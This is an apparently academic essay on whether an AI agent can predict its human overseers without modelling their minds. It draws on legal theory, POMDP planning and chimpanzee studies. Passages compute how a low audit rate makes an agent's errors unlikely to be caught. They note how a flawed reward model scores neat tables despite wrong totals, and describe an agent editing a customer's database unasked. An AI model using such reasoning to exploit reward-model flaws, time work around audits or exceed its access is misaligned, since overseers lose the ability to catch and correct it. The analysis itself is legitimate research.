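This observer misses that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticizing anyone who doesn't. Hart calls this the internal point of view, the view of people who accept a rule as a standard for themselves and others. Officials who hold it punish someone *because* he broke the rule. A judge deciding a case asks what the rule requires, and she can't sensibly answer that by predicting her own verdict. Hart also notes that someone who has bribed the police may have no chance of being punished and still have a legal obligation, so having an obligation can't just mean being likely to be punished for disobedience.

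The observer mostly loses understanding. Hart grants that he predicts fairly well, and on an ordinary day at the crossing he will predict about as well as any driver. He may do worse when a rule is new. Suppose the city announces that from Monday a flashing blue light also means stop. The drivers expect one another to stop on Monday, but the observer has never seen a blue light, so he has no basis for predicting that they will.

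He can make up much of this loss without attributing beliefs if he learns that drivers usually do what the city announces. He can then treat the announcement as another sign, like the red light. Andrews's later paper *The Folk Psychological Spiral* suggests that people do something similar, relying on shared norms instead of causal models of minds and learning many of those norms from how people typically act and how others respond to violations.

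Hart also allows for an observer who does not accept the group's rules but reports that its members do. This observer attributes an attitude to the group, which is a small step toward mindreading. An AI agent in that position would know that reviewers treat the company's checklist as binding, so it could predict how they will apply a new item without a view on what any one reviewer believes about a particular report.

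### Tests, reward models, audits and checklists

Whether a procedure is enough to predict from can be stated precisely. Let X be the work that the agent submits, R the procedure as people actually carry it out, V the verdict, and M some fact about a person's knowledge or wishes. M is useless to a predictor who already knows X and R if

P(V | X, R, M) = P(V | X, R),

which means that learning M doesn't change the probability of any verdict. Procedures differ in how nearly they meet this condition.

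A fixed test can be predicted from its procedure alone. Suppose a program adds up the rows of each table in a report and rejects the report if a total is wrong. Once the totals are corrected, the report passes, whatever the reviewer thinks of the draft. The programmer's wishes shaped the test, but knowing them helps an agent predict the result only if it can't see the code, because they are then evidence of what the test checks.

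Developers train a learned reward model on many human judgments so that it can score outputs in place of the human raters. After training, its score depends only on its parameters and the text it receives. If all the raters changed their minds, the scores would stay the same until the developers retrained the model. The condition therefore holds here too, but knowing the procedure means having the model's parameters, perhaps billions of them, and running the model.

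An agent without that access has to approximate the reward model. It could learn from scored examples, or it could consider what the raters wanted. The raters' wishes may be a very good guide, except where the reward model learned something else. If the raters wanted correct totals and the model learned to reward neat tables, an agent that reasons from the raters' wishes will expect a low score for a neat table with a wrong total. An agent that has only looked for patterns in the scores may well predict the high score. Behavior reading can therefore be the better method for a reward model with such errors.

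Random audits combine a mechanical step, selecting the reports, with a human one, reviewing them. Suppose a company audits 5% of reports and a random number generator chooses them. The chance that it picks at least one of a given 20 reports is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Knowing more about the auditors wouldn't improve these estimates, because they don't know which reports will be chosen either.

Once a report is selected for audit, a person reads it, and what she knows can affect whether she finds an error. If 5% of reports are audited and auditors notice a wrong total 80% of the time, the chance that they catch a given faulty report is 4%. An auditor who has heard about problems with this table may look harder and notice the error 95% of the time, but that raises the overall chance only to 4.75%. When the audit rate is low, an agent can ignore what auditors know with little loss of accuracy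 in its predictions, at least until it learns that its report has been selected.

How well a checklist predicts a reviewer's answers depends on its items. "Do the rows add up to the total?" has one right answer, and any competent reviewer who checks will find it. The agent still needs to know which version she opens, which it can get from the log, and whether she checks at all. On the fiftieth checklist of the day she may tick the box without looking, much as users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission request.

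Circumstances can predict this kind of lapse better than values do. In an experiment Andrews cites, John Darley and Daniel Batson found that seminary students were less likely to help a person in need when the students were running late. Similarly, the time left before a deadline may predict a reviewer's lapses better than how much she cares about accuracy. Taking her knowledge into account still improves the forecast when it comes from a source the agent's records don't cover, such as a colleague's remark at lunch. An item like "Does the summary mention the main risks?" is a different case, because the reviewer must decide which risks are the main ones.

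### Where discretion enters

Hart argued that any general rule has clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but it may or may not exclude bicycles or roller skates, so an official has to choose. Suppose the company's reviewers must reject any report that contains a "material" error, and a total of $4 million is off by $12 because of rounding. An agent can't derive the verdict from the rule alone. A reviewer who mainly wants to keep customers from being misled will probably accept the report, while one who mainly fears blame may reject it.

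When a procedure leaves a decision to the reviewer's discretion, the procedure alone isn't enough to predict it. Knowing the reviewer's wishes would improve the forecast, but so might knowing her last thirty decisions about rounding errors or her reputation for strictness. Prediction from past behavior therefore remains possible as long as there are records to draw on.

A reviewer's role and procedures probably won't be enough to predict her verdict when an agent does something nobody foresaw. For example, an agent might trace a wrong total to a mistake in a customer's database and correct the database, though no one had asked it to or told it not to. The reviewer has no checklist item or earlier case to go by. She will probably want to know why the agent did it. She may conclude that it was being helpful, that it was covering up an error of its own, or that it doesn't respect limits on its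 access, and her verdict will depend on which explanation she believes.

Andrews expects people to turn to beliefs and desires in anomalous situations like this one, although here the strange behavior is the agent's and the reviewer is explaining it. To predict her verdict in any detail, the agent would have to anticipate what she will think it was trying to do. A behavior reader could use a crude regularity, such as that reviewers penalize changes they learn about late. It could rightly conclude from this that it should report the correction promptly, but not whether a prompt report will satisfy her.

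Appeal rules can make an outcome depend on someone's mental state, much as a murder conviction usually depends on what the accused intended. Suppose the agent's user may appeal a rejection, and a second reviewer must overturn it if the first did not know that a corrected version existed. If the second reviewer decides only from the folder's log, an agent with the same log can predict the result without attributing knowledge to anyone. If she also interviews the first reviewer, the result can again depend on what that reviewer heard at lunch.

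The possibility of an appeal may also influence the original decision, because the first reviewer may consider what the second will think of it. This begins Bermúdez's regress. In practice, both reviewers may settle into a routine in which, say, nine out of ten rejections survive appeal. An agent could then predict the outcomes of appeals quite well from that figure, as long as users keep appealing the same kinds of rejection.

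## What must a model of the environment contain when an overseer is part of it?

A colleague's remark at lunch can change a reviewer's verdict even though the report, the checklist and the folder's log stay the same. An AI agent that plans ahead needs a model of its environment, and the theory of planning specifies fairly exactly what that model must contain when the environment includes such a reviewer.

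### Planning when part of the situation is hidden

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, and "partially observable" means that the agent can't see the whole state. As Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) define it in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, a POMDP consists mainly of:

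- a set of states *s*, and the probability of starting in each one
- a set of actions *a* that the agent can take
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows if the agent takes action a in state s
- a set of observations *o*, and a function O(o | a, s′), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′
- a reward function, which scores each step, and a number of steps to plan for.

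A hidden state is a quantity that affects what happens next but that the agent can't observe directly. The agent estimates it by keeping a probability b(s) for every possible state s. Planning theorists call this set of probabilities the agent's "belief". A robot that is 80% sure a door is locked has a belief in this sense without attributing beliefs to anybody.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

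b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s′. The agent multiplies it by the probability of the observation in that state, then divides so that the new probabilities add up to 1. An agent that keeps only these probabilities can plan as well as one that remembers everything it has done and seen.

### The reviewer as a hidden state

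Suppose the agent has submitted its report with the correct total, and the reviewer may have read only the early draft with the wrong one. The hidden state is whether she has done so. From its records, the agent puts the probability at 0.3. If she has read only the draft, she rejects the report with probability 0.9. Otherwise she rejects it with probability 0.05, for unrelated reasons. The agent's forecast of rejection is

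0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305.

This forecast is right on average, since reviewers in this position will reject about 30% of such reports. But in each case the true probability is either 0.9 or 0.05, so the forecast is always far from it.

A model containing only present facts about the report, the checklist and the files in the folder could do no better, because those facts are the same whether or not she has read the corrected version. To satisfy the Markov condition, the state must include something about her past.

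Now suppose she leaves a comment asking someone to check the figures. She does this with probability 0.5 if she has read only the draft and 0.1 if she hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has read only the draft rises to

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

If the comment matters only as evidence of what she has read, the forecast of rejection rises to about 0.63. The absence of a comment is evidence too:

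| What the agent has observed | Probability that she has read only the draft | Forecast of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.305 |
| A comment about the figures | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| No comment by the end of the day | 0.19 | 0.21 |

These differences can change what the agent should do. Suppose a rejection causes ten hours of extra work. The agent can ask her to open the corrected version, which delays the decision by four hours but lowers the probability of rejection to 0.05. Before she comments, asking saves an average of 2.55 hours of work, which is less than the delay, so the agent shouldn't ask. After the comment, asking saves an average of about 5.8 hours, so it should.

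So far, the calculation is behavior reading with one unobserved circumstance, and it attributes no beliefs to her. The hidden state is which files she has opened, and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 could come from past verdicts.

### What her next action depends on

The example needs only one past event because her verdict depends on nothing else. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes what the state must contain in general. It studies teams of agents that each make their own observations. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives its next action for every history of observations it might have.

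If all the other agents follow fixed policies, the one that is still planning faces "a complex but normal single-agent POMDP". This supports treating oversight as dynamics, because the planner can treat other people as part of its environment. But the hidden state in its model must include the other agents' observation histories as well as the state of the physical world, because their policies turn those histories into actions.

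Nair and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which you and a partner face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other riches. Each of you can open a door or listen, and a player who listens hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose you both listen once and you hear a growl on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left is now 0.85. Your partner's next move depends on what your partner heard, and the probability that your partner also heard a growl on the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. To plan well, you have to keep track of both where the tiger might be and what your partner might have heard.

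A reviewer who receives one of four kinds of message every day can have any of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 observation histories after ten days, so the agent needs a shorter summary of her history.

The reviewer's own estimate of the probability that the total is wrong may be such a summary. In a POMDP, a planner's probabilities contain everything in its history that matters for choosing the best action. So if the reviewer weighs her evidence correctly and acts on the result, the AI agent can replace her million possible histories with that one number. This gives the modest version of the collapse claim a mathematical basis.

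The argument depends on her reasoning this way. If she instead forms an opinion from the first version she opens and ignores everything after that, the first file in the log would predict her verdict better than the belief she ought to have.

Other short summaries don't involve beliefs at all. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of a waiter who may not need to know how the cook prepares the food, only how long it will take. They prove that a planner can replace a full model of its surroundings with a smaller local model without loss, as long as the local model includes the right summary of how everything else influences the part being modeled. Most of what happens in the reviewer's day matters to the AI agent only through its effect on her comments and verdict.

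This theorem assumes that the planner already has the full model and knows the other agents' policies. It shows that a small summary can be enough, but an AI agent with only a log and a list of verdicts would still have to find the summary.

Sometimes the records don't contain what the agent needs. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of methods for predicting other agents, notes that a method can take the entire history as input and try to reconstruct the factors behind another agent's decisions. If those factors are missing from the input and the method can't reconstruct them, its predictions can be very unreliable. The remark at lunch is such a factor if the agent never hears about it. Attributing beliefs wouldn't help, because the agent would attribute the wrong one.

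Albrecht and Stone also distinguish agents whose behavior is fixed from agents that adapt. A reviewer who has just been embarrassed by a missed error may become stricter, and if she does, a policy based only on the current report will no longer predict her decisions. The agent can include the earlier error in her history and treat her pattern of learning as one fixed policy. The POMDP's mathematics still applies, but the histories become longer and the agent has fewer examples of each.

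### Same information, different priorities

Suppose a second reviewer, Dana, has also read only the faulty draft. Both women think the total is wrong with probability 0.9. A rejection causes a delay, which has a cost *d* for the person deciding, and letting a wrong total through has a cost *w*. If *q* is her probability that the total is wrong, a rational reviewer rejects the report when

q × w > d, or equivalently q > d/w.

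Suppose *w* is 10 for both of them. The original reviewer isn't in a hurry, so *d* is 2 for her and she rejects whenever *q* is above 0.2. Dana has promised the report to a customer today, so her *d* is 9.5 and she rejects only above 0.95. Given the same evidence and belief, the original reviewer rejects and Dana accepts.

The model needs another parameter because no summary of what the reviewers have read could predict both verdicts. In this calculation, that parameter is the ratio d/w, which measures how much each reviewer wants to avoid a delay compared with an error. If the agent models each reviewer as a planner, the parameter belongs in her reward function.

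The agent could use a cruder parameter instead. It might record that, after reading only a faulty draft, the original reviewer rejects 90% of reports and Dana rejects 10%. These rates predict ordinary verdicts just as well, though they don't explain why the two reviewers differ. But if Dana's customer extends the deadline by a week, an agent that represents how bad each outcome is for her can lower *d* to 2 and predict a rejection without first seeing new verdicts.

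### Interactive POMDPs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP to planning around agents with beliefs and preferences. Each state in this interactive POMDP combines a physical state with a model of the other agent. The planner is usually unsure which model is right, so it assigns probabilities to several.

In the general definition, a model of the other agent consists of her observation history, a function that turns any history into probabilities of actions, and a description of how the environment supplies her observations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide these models into two kinds. *Intentional* models attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choice to her, and a footnote connects this with Dennett's intentional stance. *Subintentional* models predict her actions without attributing these to her. One simple subintentional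 model gives all her actions equal probability, another assumes that she chooses each action with some fixed frequency, and a more powerful one treats her as a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states.

With an intentional model, the planner predicts what the reviewer will observe, works out how this would change her beliefs, and then calculates which action would be best for her. With a subintentional model, it adds the predicted observation to her history and applies the function. So even a planner that attributes no beliefs to her may have to estimate what she has seen, which may or may not amount to representing what she knows.

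The framework also assumes that a planner can't observe another agent's beliefs or change them directly. It can influence them only by changing something that agent can observe. For example, the AI agent can leave the reviewer a note, but it can't directly correct her belief about the total.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested the framework on another version of the tiger game, in which each player can also hear a creak when the other opens a door. They compared an interactive planner with an ordinary POMDP that treated the other player as noise, with fixed probabilities of 0.1 for opening each door and 0.8 for listening. These probabilities are an average over everything the other player might believe about the tiger, much like the 0.305 forecast for the reviewer.

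The interactive planner started without knowing what the other player believed. After listening once and hearing a growl on the left but no creak, it predicted that the other player would open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. In three-step games, these sharper forecasts contributed to plans with a higher expected reward. In a one-step game, the two planners did equally well.

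This supports the collapse claim less than it may seem to. The noise model was a poor comparison because it could not change its forecast whatever happened, and the other player was rational by construction. Every intentional model also determines some function from histories to actions, and a subintentional model containing the same function would make the same predictions. In practice, an intentional planner can calculate that function from the reviewer's beliefs and preferences, even for histories that have never occurred, while an agent that doesn't attribute beliefs and preferences to the reviewer has to learn it from records.

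Converting an interactive POMDP into an ordinary one can also be awkward. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, point out that the transition function would have to include the other agent's changing beliefs. Defining it would require solving that agent's decision problem first, and the usual methods for POMDPs don't apply to such functions. This is an obstacle for someone trying to remove an intentional model they started with, but much less of one for an agent that has learned the reviewer's behavior from data.

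The reviewer may in turn be predicting the AI agent, which brings back Bermúdez's regress of beliefs about beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a chosen level. With M candidate models at each level, planning with *l* levels requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten candidates and three levels. The lowest level is either a subintentional model or an agent that treats everyone else as noise. So even this intentional framework relies, at its lowest level, on predicting others without mindreading.

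### Different minds that act alike

An intentional model can also contain more detail than prediction requires. One reviewer might be 90% sure that the total is wrong and reject it if she is more than 20% sure, while another is about 82% sure and rejects it if he is more than about 11% sure. Both would reject it, although their beliefs and priorities differ.

The two reviewers are easier to compare in odds. The more confident reviewer's probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and her threshold of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence would have to cut her odds by a factor of 36 to bring her down to her threshold. The less confident reviewer's odds are 4.5 to 1 and her threshold is 1 to 8, so her odds would also have to fall by a factor of 36. If both respond to evidence by Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies their odds by the same amount, so they will reach the same verdict whatever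 they learn about the report.

Such models are behaviorally equivalent, meaning they predict the same actions after every possible sequence of observations. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, prove that a planner can keep one model from each equivalent group, give it the group's combined probability, and still produce the same plan. In a four-step tiger game, merging equivalent models reduced the computing time from 5.8 seconds to 0.47 seconds. With eight steps, the planner ran out of memory without merging but finished in 10.5 seconds with it.

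Models that predict the same action today are not necessarily behaviorally equivalent. A reviewer who is 60% sure that the total is wrong and rejects above 50% would also reject the report now. But evidence that halves her odds would change her decision without changing that of the other two. Zeng and Doshi call models *actionally equivalent* when they predict the same action at one particular step. Merging such models generally makes the plan only approximate.

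Zeng and Doshi merge models that differ only in the beliefs they attribute to the other agent, but the same idea works for preferences. Pynadath and Marsella applied it to a kind of oversight in *Minimal Mental Models* (2007). In their simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on another student while a teacher decides whom to scold or punish. The bully doesn't know how much weight the teacher gives to the bully, the victim and a student who looks on. Dividing the possible weights into steps of 0.1 gives 66 candidate models of the teacher.

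The teacher can choose any of seven actions in response to each of four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker do, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible punishment policies. Yet each type of bully had to distinguish only four or five of the 66 models, because the rest duplicated the behavior of those few. When Pynadath and Marsella also merged models that the bully could confuse without being worse off, two to four remained.

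A bully could replace each remaining model with a plain description of when the teacher punishes whom, and would then not need to model what she cares about. But the program used the intentional stance to find the groups. It worked out what a teacher with each set of preferences would do, and found that most distinctions between her possible states of mind didn't matter. The results also depend on a very simple classroom in which the teacher knows exactly what kind of bully she faces.

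How far a planner can merge models depends on which situations it has to predict. The reviewers who are 90% and 82% sure are equivalent as long as only their evidence changes. If their manager tells both of them to reject only when they are at least 85% sure, the more confident one still rejects the report and the other accepts it. An agent that had merged them would lack the information to predict this difference. Pynadath and Marsella also mention an exception for a planner that may care about someone's state of mind for its own sake. A teacher might prefer that her students like her rather than fear her, even if they obey either way.

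### Keeping only forecasts

Behavioral equivalence removes distinctions from a model of the reviewer's mind. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) goes further and describes the state of an environment entirely by forecasts of what the agent would observe. This is the strongest formal argument for modeling oversight as part of the environment's dynamics.

A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "wait a day and see a comment, then ask for a decision and see a rejection". The forecast for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of such forecasts from which the agent can calculate the forecast for every other test. Littman and colleagues prove that such a list can represent any environment that a finite POMDP can, and that it needs no more tests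 than the smallest such POMDP has states.

One of their examples has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right at random, except at the ends. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end and shows a 1 if it was already there, and a 0 otherwise. Floating always shows a 0, so the agent never sees the position directly. A record of the last few observations isn't enough to predict what the next reset will show, because that can depend on how many times the system has floated since the last reset.

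A POMDP handles this by keeping probabilities for the five positions. Littman and colleagues show that the agent can predict everything about the system without a variable for its own position. Two forecasts are enough: the probability of seeing a 1 if the agent resets now, and the probability of seeing a 1 if it floats once and then resets.

The same thing works for the reviewer. If *b* is the probability that she has read only the draft and *P* is the forecast that she will reject the report, then

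P = 0.9b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.85b.

The agent can calculate either number from the other, so it can store *P* and drop *b*. When she leaves a comment, it can update the forecast directly:

new P = (0.445P − 0.018) ÷ (0.4P + 0.065).

Starting from 0.305, the formula gives 0.63, as before. The formula comes from substituting *P* for *b* in Bayes' rule, but an agent could in principle learn its four coefficients from past comments and verdicts. The agent could also use *P* to decide when to ask her to open the corrected version, because asking is worth the delay whenever *P* is above 0.45. It never needs a variable for what she has read, let alone what she believes.

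Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, emphasize that these models are "expressed entirely in terms of observable quantities". They also show that the models are strictly more general than POMDPs, because some systems need only a short list of forecasts but have no finite POMDP. They trace the difference to the coefficients in the update, which, unlike the probabilities that define a POMDP, can be negative (like the −0.018 in the reviewer's formula). *Tensor Decomposition for Multi-agent Predictive State Representation* (2020) extends the approach to several agents.

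The idea is also close to an ordinary way of training AI models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that developers can train a model to predict future observations directly from the past, "without explicitly invoking the concept of latent state" ("latent" means hidden).

This refutes one form of the collapse claim. An AI can reliably predict an overseer without a separate variable for her beliefs, or even for what she has seen. Unlike the Martians' predictions, this argument doesn't depend on unlimited computing power, because the list of forecasts can be as short as the list of hidden states it replaces.

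But the agent's forecast still contains the information about the reviewer. Anyone who knows the two constants can recover *b* from it, since b = (P − 0.05) ÷ 0.85. More generally, *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) notes that a sufficient set of forecasts also encodes any belief state in the POMDP. A defender of the collapse claim can therefore argue that the agent has kept its estimate of what the reviewer has seen and only changed the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The mathematics works equally well whether the number is described as being about her reading or her verdict, so it can't settle which description is right.

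When more than one thing is hidden, a single forecast is no longer enough to work out the probability of each. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the report will go to the original reviewer or to Dana, who rejects with probability 0.1 after reading only the draft and 0.05 otherwise. A rejection forecast of 0.305 could mean that the original reviewer is certain to get the report and will have read only the draft with probability 0.3. It could also mean that the original reviewer will get the report with probability 0.47, and that whoever gets it will have read only the draft with probability 0.6.

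The two cases require different forecasts once a comment arrives. If both women comment equally often, the forecast should rise to 0.63 when the agent is sure that the original reviewer has the report, but only to about 0.43 when it might be Dana. The agent therefore needs forecasts for further tests, such as a rejection that follows a comment. Four forecasts are always enough here because there are four hidden states. Either woman may have the report, and she may or may not have read only the draft. The list of forecasts has to preserve every difference in knowledge or priorities that could affect what the agent will observe, but it can ignore other differences, as behavioral equivalence does.

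The theorem guarantees that a suitable list of forecasts exists, but not that an agent can learn it. In 2001, Littman and colleagues wrote that they could only speculate about how well such learning would work. The agent also needs a coefficient for every kind of event that might change its forecasts. If Dana's customer has never extended a deadline before, her past verdicts may not determine how an extension should change the forecast, and the agent may or may not be able to generalize from what it has learned elsewhere. An agent that attributes priorities to Dana can use them to predict the effect of an extension, but its prediction will be wrong if she doesn't care about the deadline.

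## Is tracking what someone has seen the same as representing what they know?

An AI agent that stores a forecast of the reviewer's verdict may also be storing an estimate of what she has read, and the mathematics doesn't determine which description is right. Psychologists who study animals have argued over a similar ambiguity since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees can't explain their predictions, so researchers look for situations in which an animal that attributes mental states would act differently from one that only predicts behavior, but such situations have been hard to find.

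### A contest for hidden fruit

In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant member of her group. The two waited in cages on either side of a middle cage, which contained two cloth bags. An experimenter put a piece of apple or banana on the subordinate's side of one bag, where the dominant couldn't see it from her door. Dominant chimpanzees take any food they can get, so the subordinate had a better chance of getting the food if the dominant didn't know where to look.

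The subordinate always watched the hiding through a gap under her door. In the "uninformed" condition, the experimenters kept the dominant's door closed while they hid the fruit. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant watched the hiding, but the experimenters then closed her door and moved the fruit behind the other bag. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched everything. The misinformed dominant was much like a reviewer who read a draft before the agent corrected its total.

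The experimenters closed the dominant's door before every contest. They opened it only when the subordinate touched the floor of the middle cage, or after 30 seconds if she stayed where she was. The subordinate therefore had to choose without seeing what the dominant was doing.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with different dominants and 16 trials per pairing. Eight of the nine got more fruit than in the matching control when the dominant was uninformed, and eight did when she was misinformed. Subordinates were also significantly more likely to stay in their own cage when the dominant had seen the hiding than when she was uninformed. The difference was in the same direction for misinformed dominants but wasn't statistically significant.

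In a second experiment, one dominant watched the fruit being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left her in place or replaced her with a dominant who had seen nothing. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit when competing against the newcomer, so they apparently kept track of who had seen what.

Hare and colleagues considered several simpler explanations. The subordinates' results didn't change over the four sessions of the first experiment, which counts against learning during the experiment. Dominants were nearly as likely to go for the fruit when they lacked accurate information, staying away in 11% of those trials and 7.6% of the control trials. The subordinates saw the dominant watch someone hide the food in both the misinformed condition and its control, so a threatening look while she watched is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

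A third experiment used two pieces of fruit, and the dominant sometimes knew the location of only one. The subordinates showed no significant preference for the other piece. By then, many dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached, which they did in 34% of trials, so what the dominants had seen mattered less. Hare and colleagues think this helps explain the lack of preference, but acknowledge that keeping track of two pieces may have been too hard for the subordinates.

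Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, is not convinced by the positive results either. Another laboratory had difficulty replicating results from feeding contests of this kind, and a dominant animal that knows where the fruit is may simply get to it faster. *Vicarious representation* reports that researchers have replicated the results of a related contest, in which both animals can see one piece of food and only the subordinate can see the other.

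The objection about speed is most serious for the misinformed condition. A faster dominant can reduce the amount of fruit the subordinate gets, but can't directly affect whether the subordinate leaves her cage, because the dominant's door is still closed then. Only the uninformed condition differed significantly from its control in how often subordinates left their cages. The evidence that chimpanzees take account of what a rival *hasn't* seen is therefore stronger than the evidence that they take account of a rival's outdated information.

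### A rule about who was facing the food

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that a chimpanzee could choose correctly by using a rule about bodies and positions, with no reference to seeing or knowing. Under their rule, quoted in the lecture notes *Social Cognition*, a rival who was present and facing the food will probably go after it, and a rival who wasn't present probably won't.

This rule gives the wrong answer in the misinformed condition, because the dominant was facing the food when the experimenters first hid it. A defender of the rule has to add a condition, for example that the dominant was facing the food when it arrived at its *present* location. Heyes quotes a similar rule for false beliefs from the psychologist Josef Perner: if someone looks while an object goes into one place, and doesn't look while it moves to another, she will go to the first place to get it.

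Derek Penn and Povinelli generalized the objection. According to Halina's *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, they explain each positive result by supposing that the animal has a rule linking what the experimenters varied to what they measured. Such a rule is always available, because a mindreader can't perceive mental states directly and has to infer them from observable evidence, such as an open door and a head turned toward the food. A behavior reader can make the same prediction from that evidence without inferring a mental state. Researchers call this the logical problem.

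According to Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, Povinelli and Vonk suppose that a behavior reader remembers many behaviors, knows the statistical relations between them and can calculate what others will probably do next. They think that attributing mental states often adds little to such predictions, and that people developed the ability to do so because it lets them *explain* behavior.

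Halina replies that a hypothesis can fit the data without being supported by them. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings fit the claim that she lost less than half a kilogram, but they don't support it, because the scale would have shown the same thing if she had lost 800 grams. Similarly, the hypothesis that chimpanzees use some behavioral rule or other fits success and failure in the feeding contests equally well, so their success doesn't support it, whereas failure would have counted against the hypothesis that they know what others see.

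This reply works well against the general form of the objection, but much less well against a particular rule stated in advance. The rule about facing the food at its present location predicts the same differences between conditions as mindreading does, and it could have failed in the same trials.

### One variable in place of many rules

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, accepts that mindreading has to start from observable behavior and circumstances, since otherwise it would be telepathy. He treats it as a special kind of behavior reading that begins when the reader uses an intervening variable, a single inner quantity that links many kinds of evidence to many predictions.

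Heyes illustrates this with thirst, which psychologists use to explain a rat's behavior. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a saline injection can each affect how often the rat presses a lever for water, how much it drinks and how much bitter quinine it tolerates. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine rules, but linking the causes to thirst and thirst to the effects takes only six. For ten causes and ten effects, direct links take 100 rules and links through thirst take 20.

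An AI agent could likewise use one variable, whether the reviewer has learned of the correction, to predict her verdict, her comments and what she tells her manager. If the agent then discovers that she also reads the minutes of team meetings, it only has to link the minutes to that variable to take them into account in all three predictions. An agent that uses separate rules for each prediction would have to add a new rule for each one.

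This suggests testing whether an animal given a new kind of evidence changes all its predictions appropriately. Heyes thinks such tests are easy to misread. She imagines a chimpanzee called Arthur, who is slow to approach food if a dominant rival hid it or watched someone hide it. Arthur now sees the rival watching a third animal that keeps glancing at a certain spot, and he is slow to approach that spot too. He may have inferred that the rival knows food is there, or he may just associate glancing with hiding, because animals that hide food tend to glance at the hiding place. Rats can learn through such indirect associations.

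Both sides also claim that their hypothesis is simpler. Behavior reading leaves out the step of forming beliefs about another's mind, but mindreading may need fewer separate rules. The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed deciding between the two hypotheses with two tasks that chimpanzees had already passed. When stealing food, they preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one in the first task, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one in the second. A mindreader can see that a competitor might notice the theft in both tasks, so its success in one should make success in the other more likely. Unconnected rules about gaze and noise would not produce this correlation.

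Andrews answers that a behavior reader could connect the tasks through the concept of *detection*, which need not involve a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee could remember that it got food when it went undetected, and group opaque tunnels with quiet trapdoors. It would learn from the same experiences as a mindreader and need the same number of links, so counting links doesn't favor either hypothesis.

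Andrews concludes that the debate draws an artificial distinction between knowledge of behavior and knowledge of minds. She argues that in some cases, knowing the behavioral regularities is the same as knowing about mental states. This would support the collapse claim, but only for predictors whose regularities are organized in the right way.

### Exposure to evidence

The concept of detection also creates a difficulty for Whiten's criterion, because the intervening variable might stand for exposure to evidence rather than knowledge. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki makes a similar point in the philosophy blog Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*. Looking straight at hidden food and glancing at it over a shoulder are different movements, but both give the onlooker access to where the food is. An animal could group them for that reason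 without any idea of what goes on in the onlooker's mind.

What someone has seen can differ from what they know. The reviewer may open the corrected file and overlook the new total, or she may read it and forget it by morning. She may also conclude that the total is right without having seen it, because the agent has always corrected such mistakes within an hour. An agent whose variable records only which files she has opened will misjudge what she knows in these cases.

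The agent's developers could make the variable follow her knowledge more closely by including how long she had the file open, how many days have passed since then and what she could have worked out from other documents. If it followed her knowledge in all these cases, and the agent used it in all the relevant predictions, we would have good reason to say that it represents what she knows. A cruder variable may still predict most verdicts, because people who open a report usually take in the figures they care about.

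Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who contributed to the same discussion, suggests that an animal's inner state represents someone's seeing or knowing if the animal can keep learning new signs that someone sees or knows something. No fixed list of cues can explain this ability. The proposal is easier to apply to an AI agent than to a chimpanzee, since researchers can control what the agent has encountered before. For example, they could teach the agent that the reviewer listens to voice messages, using only examples in which she learns of a change to a deadline. They could then check whether the agent expects a voice message about the total to affect her verdict.

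### The behavior-reading demon

Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence of tracking as evidence of representing. Butterfill, in *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, argues that representing someone's mental state is only one way to track it. Within limits, an animal can track what a rival sees by representing only the rival's line of sight. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) gives a similar example of someone who has no concept of toxins but can use smell to track which foods are toxic.

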